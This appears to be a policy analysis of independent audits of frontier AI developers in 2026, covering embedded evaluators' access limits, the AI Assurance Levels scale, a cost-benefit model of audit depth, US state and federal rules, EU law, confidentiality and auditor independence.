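Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, the forum's voluntary standard. METR used it in its report on four companies, and SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has used it too. A common format makes assessors' terms easier to compare but doesn't improve them, and the forum acknowledges that evaluators need far more than AEF-1.

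### Whether restricted assessments are worth having

Critics of these arrangements can argue that a weak assessment is worse than none. The company chooses the assessors, decides what they may examine, approves many of the people they talk to, and can end the arrangement. It can still announce that independent experts are working in its offices. Legislators may then see less need to require proper audits, and a respected evaluator that accepts poor terms makes it harder for later evaluators to insist on better terms.

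Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She compared their position to that of an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz collects objections from former OpenAI safety researchers, who find the conditions unacceptable. EconoTimes reports that even Apollo had said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

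The lack of access to Slack probably matters more than it seems to, because messages show who objected to a decision and what people expected to go wrong, while formal documents describe what the team decided. OpenAI could reasonably worry about giving outsiders a searchable archive of everything from salaries to acquisitions, and evaluators have security problems too. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But assessors who work on company devices in company offices don't need their own copy of the archive, and OpenAI could give them access to only the channels used by the teams they are assessing.

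OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Among the assessors, METR supported testing the mechanics of outside evaluation before adding the friction of formal oversight, as long as nobody confused the two. Transluce likewise calls its pilot a first step and says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of oversight. Apollo Research insisted on "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

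These rights are the best answer to the critics, because an assessor who can publish a list of refused requests gives legislators evidence that voluntary access is not enough. They work only if the assessor says bluntly which refusals prevented which conclusions. A sentence such as "We could not determine whether the claim is true, because OpenAI refused us the monitoring logs for August" would embarrass the company in a way that a general section on limitations would not. Apollo Research itself warned in September that embedded evaluations may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

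In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and disclosed the redactions. This is some evidence that embedded assessors will publish unwelcome findings, but one case can't show how METR or any other assessor would behave if a finding threatened a major release.

### How the 2026 arrangements rate on the AAL scale

Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for audits of whole companies, so none of these assessments matches a level exactly. The table gives a rough grade for each component.

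| Component | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | AAL-2 if it lasts for months | AAL-2 | AAL-1 |
| Access to systems | AAL-2, perhaps higher in places | AAL-2 for selected models | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 records |
| Access to the organisation | AAL-2 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | AAL-1, plus safety cases |
| Methods | AAL-2 for the risks examined | AAL-2 for the four claims | AAL-2 in part |
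| Auditor's status | AAL-1, since nobody accredits assessors | AAL-1, for the same reason | AAL-1, for the same reason |
| Share of the company's risks covered | AAL-1 | AAL-1 | AAL-1 |

METR's access at Anthropic is the strongest of the three, mainly because staff may talk to the team freely. Apollo's access to training data would be typical of AAL-3 if it covered all models. The bottom row lowers every grade because these teams concentrate on the risk that models will act against their developers, and their reports will contain little about stolen weights or users who become dependent on a chatbot. SecureBio and Accenture may widen the coverage at Anthropic.

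The scale also leaves out how much auditors may publish, which mattered a lot in 2026. Two assessments with the same access could both earn AAL-2 even if one public report included the evidence and the other only the conclusion. Auditors could address this by giving two grades, one for their own assurance and one for the assurance an outsider could get from the public report. METR's November assessment would score noticeably lower on the second.

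Charnock and colleagues recommend more than any of the OpenAI pilots provides. They want continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. They would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of models. OpenAI's published plans concentrate on monitoring and alignment. A pilot that ends after six weeks or four months also leaves the company without these assessors until the next one begins, and the company may train its next large model in the meantime.

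By December, METR and Apollo had arrangements that resembled AAL-2 for a few questions, but nobody had audited a whole company at that level. Many of the remaining requirements no longer depended on new technology. OpenAI could give assessors access to Slack channels, drop the list of approved staff and allow results on internal-only models by changing its terms. The January forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 was therefore more accurate about the methods than about companies' willingness to accept them.

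The forecast of "possibly early 2027" for AAL-3 looks much less likely to come true, because that level requires a lead auditor who has spent years at the company. Anthropic's embedded team had been in place for less than two months by early December, and Apollo's pilot is due to last four months.

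## How much assurance a decision needs

Whether an audit is good enough depends on how its results will be used. An audit gives enough assurance for a decision if the people affected would gain less from a deeper audit than it would cost. The same report can therefore be sufficient for a hospital choosing a chatbot but nearly useless to a government signing a treaty.

The argument for matching the level to the decision has three premises:

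1. A wrong conclusion does more harm in some decisions than in others.
2. A company is more likely to mislead its auditor when it has more to gain.
3. Deeper audits cost more money and staff time, and expose more secrets.

If these premises are true, the level of assurance should rise with the possible harm and the company's incentive to mislead, and fall with the cost. Brundage and colleagues reason similarly. The argument also assumes that somebody will act on a bad result. If a government had already decided to allow every release, even a perfect audit would not stop any of them.

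### Four decisions

A hospital that buys a chatbot can test it on the hospital's own cases, insist on a contract that allows cancellation, and stop using the product within a day. The hospital mostly needs to know that the safeguards work and that it will get the version the auditor tested. An AAL-1 audit plus a check of the version would probably be enough for a chatbot that books appointments, but one that suggests drug doses would justify AAL-2.

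An insurer can accept more uncertainty than its customers can, because it can charge for that uncertainty and cap its payouts. But a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. The insurer therefore needs to know how the developer handles incidents and system changes, which requires an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

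When a regulator permits a release, many of the people at risk have no part in the decision. The company has a lot to lose from a delay, and nobody can take back model weights once the public has downloaded them. AAL-2 seems the minimum here, and AAL-3 is more appropriate if the decision depends on whether the company has hidden a failed test. The regulator can also err by blocking a useful model, so it needs good evidence of danger as well as of safety.

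A government that relies on a treaty has to consider that a rival state might help its companies cheat. It therefore needs AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide. When sufficient assurance isn't available, decision-makers can lower the stakes. Two governments could start by limiting only very large training runs in declared data centres. A regulator could allow a release to 1,000 vetted customers first, and an insurer could cap its payout at $10 million.

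### Comparing the cost with the losses avoided

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. Automation might lower these costs, but auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

Suppose there is a chance π that a company has a serious problem, and that catching it would prevent a loss of L. If a deeper audit raises the chance of catching the problem from d₁ to d₂, it reduces the expected loss by π(d₂ − d₁)L. The deeper audit is worth its extra cost C if

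L > C / (π(d₂ − d₁)).

The table assumes a 10% chance of a problem. The costs fit the published estimates, but the detection rates are invented for illustration.

| Level | Cost | Chance of catching an honest error | Loss above which this level is worth adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $450,000 | 30% | $15 million |
| AAL-2 | $1 million | 60% | $18 million |
| AAL-3 | $4 million | 85% | $120 million |

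On these figures, a hospital with $5 million at stake shouldn't pay for any of the audits. But if 200 such hospitals use the same chatbot and the same fault would affect them all, the total loss is $1 billion. Moving from AAL-2 to AAL-3 would save them $25 million on average, for an extra $3 million. No single hospital would pay for this, and each would prefer that the others did. An audit can therefore be well worth its price even if no customer asks for one, which is a good argument for making the developer pay.

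The calculation changes if the company is lying. Suppose audits at AAL-1, AAL-2 and AAL-3 would then catch the problem 2%, 5% and 60% of the time. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would be worth it only for losses above $183 million, while moving from AAL-2 to AAL-3 would be worth it for losses above $55 million. A stronger incentive to mislead therefore makes AAL-3 more worthwhile and AAL-2 less so. Someone who expects lies should probably skip AAL-2 and either pay for AAL-3 or save the money.

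Nobody knows these inputs well. The next table shows how much the case for AAL-3 over AAL-2 depends on them, with the extra cost fixed at $3 million.

| Chance of a serious problem | Added chance of catching it | Loss above which AAL-3 is worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 points | $20 million |
| 10% | 25 points | $120 million |
| 1% | 5 points | $6 billion |

All three rows are defensible, yet the highest threshold is 300 times the lowest, so anyone who presents such a calculation as conclusive is overstating what it shows.

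The uncertainty matters much less when the stakes are extreme. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and had a 0.1% chance of happening, raising the chance of detection by ten percentage points would be worth $100 million, far more than the price of an audit. Secrecy, the supply of auditors and unfinished technology are what limit audits for decisions of that size.

### What American rules require

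Illinois's AI safety act requires annual audits, starting on 1 January 2028, of developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

Summaries of the act differ on what the auditor must check. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* describes audits of compliance with the whole law. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the act, describes audits of compliance with only the act's section on safety frameworks. The narrower reading is probably right because it follows the wording more closely. Under that reading, an auditor could give a clean report to a developer that had broken the separate requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

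Even the narrower audit could be quite thorough. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must implement their frameworks as well as publish them, and the frameworks must cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models internally. To check whether staff follow the frameworks, auditors would need decision records and interviews, which are part of AAL-2. LegiScan's summary lists requirements for access, reporting and publication, but no level of assurance. Without a required level, a company could ask for the least thorough audit its auditor will sign.

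Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must come out within 30 days. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the report. An auditor who owns no shares in the developer would still want to be hired again next year. The penalties are modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation, roughly the price of one AAL-2 audit, and up to $3 million for later ones.

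Latham & Watkins point out that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 contain no such audit duty. A May 2026 bill in the New York State Senate (2026) proposed adding verification by a third party unaffiliated with the developer. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, so a company that barely uses them could comply by saying so. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks, which makes a company's statements somewhat more reliable, but only if someone can detect violations.

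*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. The report accepts that California must strengthen its system of outside assessment. That seems right, because officials can't verify much without people who know how to do it.

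The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies nationally but is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are its six signatories. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the two-page text of 29 September 2026 calls for four layers of control:

- controls on what models can do during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls
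- an independent outside "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they work
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies agreed to dates. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will hire an auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety". Monitoring needs continuing access, whereas the assessment of controls described in the accord could be a single visit. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

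The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place, a month after the December deadline for hiring an auditor. An auditor who started work on 2 January might have no agreed standards to check the controls against. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an AAL-1 audit or something weaker.

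Members of Congress have drafted stronger measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on independent verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Obernolte's July bill, includes "Independent Evaluation" in its full name and would give the federal government oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

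If a federal law let the government block releases, what an audit has to achieve would depend on who had the burden of proof. An audit with too little evidence would be a reason to delay the release if the company had to show that its model was safe, but the release would go ahead if the government had to show that the model was dangerous. Poor access would favour the company in the second case, so a law that put the burden on the government would need to give evaluators especially strong rights of access.

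### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act (2024) relies mainly on officials. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks, but they don't have to hire an auditor. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The developer doesn't choose the examiner. But the Commission decides case by case whether to use these powers, so a company could go for years without an examination.

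The voluntary code of practice (2025) that accompanies the act goes further on outside testing. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models for the most serious risks. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more. The code covers tests of models, not an audit of the whole company.

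The EU's Digital Services Act (2022), which covers online platforms and search engines, is much more specific. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer its questions. The auditor must not have sold them related services in the previous 12 months, audit them for more than ten years in a row, or charge a fee that depends on the result. Rules the European Commission adopted in 2023 require reasonable assurance and a separate conclusion on each duty.

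| Rule | What outsiders examine | Access | Level of assurance | Who oversees the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the duty to have and follow a safety framework | The act sets requirements | None in the bill's summary | State officials receive the report |
| New York RAISE Act | No required audit | None for auditors | None | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | No required audit | None for auditors | None | Nobody, though a separate law creates a register |
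| EU AI Act | The most capable models, if the Commission decides to | API, source code and other means | None | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Models, for the most serious risks | Whatever is "adequate" | None | Nobody directly |
| White House Accord | Whether safety controls work | None specified | None | A committee of the company's own board |
| Digital Services Act | Compliance with duties on platforms | All relevant data and premises | Reasonable | No dedicated body |

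Lawmakers could copy the right of access and the limits on consulting almost word for word, but the requirement for reasonable assurance is harder to transfer. Many duties on platforms are vague, such as reducing "systemic risks" by proportionate means, so each platform largely writes its own standard. Reasonable assurance then means only that the auditor is very confident the platform met that standard. Safety frameworks at AI companies have the same weakness.

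Reasonable assurance corresponds roughly to AAL-2, and audits at that level can't reliably detect hidden training runs. A better AI law could require reasonable assurance that a developer followed its framework, but accept a lower, clearly labelled level of assurance that it has disclosed all its models.

### Protecting secrets

The most serious objection to deep access is that auditors could leak a company's secrets or have them stolen. Suppose each auditor has a one in 1,000 chance each year of leaking something that would cost the company $5 billion. Giving 12 auditors full access would then add an expected cost of about $60 million a year, far more than their fees. Stolen model weights could also harm the public.

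One reply to the objection that auditors might leak confidential material is that companies already take this risk with their staff. If 600 employees can see the material, 12 auditors add only 2% to the number of people who could leak it, so it would be strange to accept the risk from employees but not from auditors. The objection is stronger when auditors keep copies on their own computers, or when the company has limited a secret to five people.

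Brundage and colleagues recommend methods from company takeovers, where a buyer often needs to study a rival's secrets before the sale. A "clean team" of the buyer's advisers reads them in a "clean room", which may be a locked office or an isolated computer system. The team stays out of any decision where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could similarly inspect training code on a company laptop with no internet connection and take away only approved notes.

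When a company checks the notes for secrets during the approval step, it also learns what the auditor suspects, so someone independent should check them instead.

Splitting the team also limits leaks. If only two of the 12 auditors could see the most valuable material, the expected cost would fall from $60 million to $10 million. But divided teams can miss problems that involve both teams' work. The security team might find an unexplained server while the model team looks for missing test results, and neither would know that the tests had run on that server. The lead auditor has to see enough of both teams' work to make such connections. Secure enclaves help auditors test a model, but they don't let anyone read the company's decisions.

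Some limits on access are outside the company's control. Export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and privacy law restricts access to some data. An auditor who works for several rivals could also carry ideas between them without meaning to, which contractual penalties for deliberate leaks can't prevent.

### Finding enough independent auditors

Auditors of AI companies need to understand AI evaluation, security and governance, and sometimes biology or another specialist field. Few people have this expertise, and many of them work for AI companies or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Other team members could take part if they disclosed their holdings, and recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor's supervision.

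Even simple independence rules are hard to meet in such a small market. Accountants often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a possible threat to its independence. If a firm audited all six signatories of the accord equally and had no other clients, each would supply about 17% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that audit firms should also take other kinds of clients. They would prefer that auditors not depend on the audited company for payment, and wanted progress on this by the end of 2026.

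Accreditation could help buyers recognise competent auditors. The same paper proposes that auditors first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then earn endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without credentials could still do technical work in limited roles, which would let university researchers learn on the job and keep strict entry requirements from worsening the shortage.

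The Transparency Coalition reports that California's AB 1405 bans anyone not on a state register from offering or conducting an AI audit. A register makes auditors easier to find and to remove, but how well it indicates competence will depend on standards that California has yet to write. Auditors also face lawsuits from companies that dislike their findings. Legal protection for careful auditors would help, provided that the public can still sue someone when an audited system causes harm.

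Many people who call for more audits would profit from them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House Accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from a rule that favoured accredited firms, as the column discloses. The argument is still sound, because without those definitions a firm that helped design a company's controls could also audit them under the accord.

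The team behind the AI Assurance Levels has similar interests. It includes staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, and from the testing company UL Solutions. Another co-author works at the AI Underwriting Company. Desai reports that this company's certificate for AI agents is now offered jointly with accountants' security examinations.

Shallow audits save developers money and embarrassment, but a large company might welcome an expensive requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $10 million. Illinois largely avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers.

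### Box-ticking and false reassurance

Audits can turn into routine paperwork that misses the risks. If a standard required auditors to try 500 particular attacks, companies would train their models to resist those 500. Standards also take years to revise, while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues want rules to set the goals of an audit and leave the methods to auditors. But this would let a company choose the auditor whose methods are easiest to pass.

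The proposed "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would write standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Repeating one AAL-2 audit in ten would add only about 10% to the total cost, and every auditor would know that someone might redo their work. To keep the industry from controlling this body, its board would include many members from outside AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove them. The body would also need access to the companies' secrets, so it would have to follow the same security rules as the auditors.

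An overseer can enforce good methods only where they exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure remains notoriously hard. Two competent auditors could follow the same standard and reach the same wrong conclusion, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with either audit.

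False reassurance does the most damage when an audit replaces a more effective check. Suppose ten companies each have a serious problem, and a regulator's own checks would identify five of those companies. If lawmakers cancelled the checks because the companies now had outside auditors, and the audits identified only three, two more companies' problems would go unnoticed. If the regulator kept its checks, the same audits could only add to what it found.

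The same danger arises when companies ask for something in return for an audit. Some proposals would protect developers from certain lawsuits if they agree to be audited. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone else worse off. For example, someone harmed by a chatbot might be unable to sue because an auditor had spent three weeks testing a different version.
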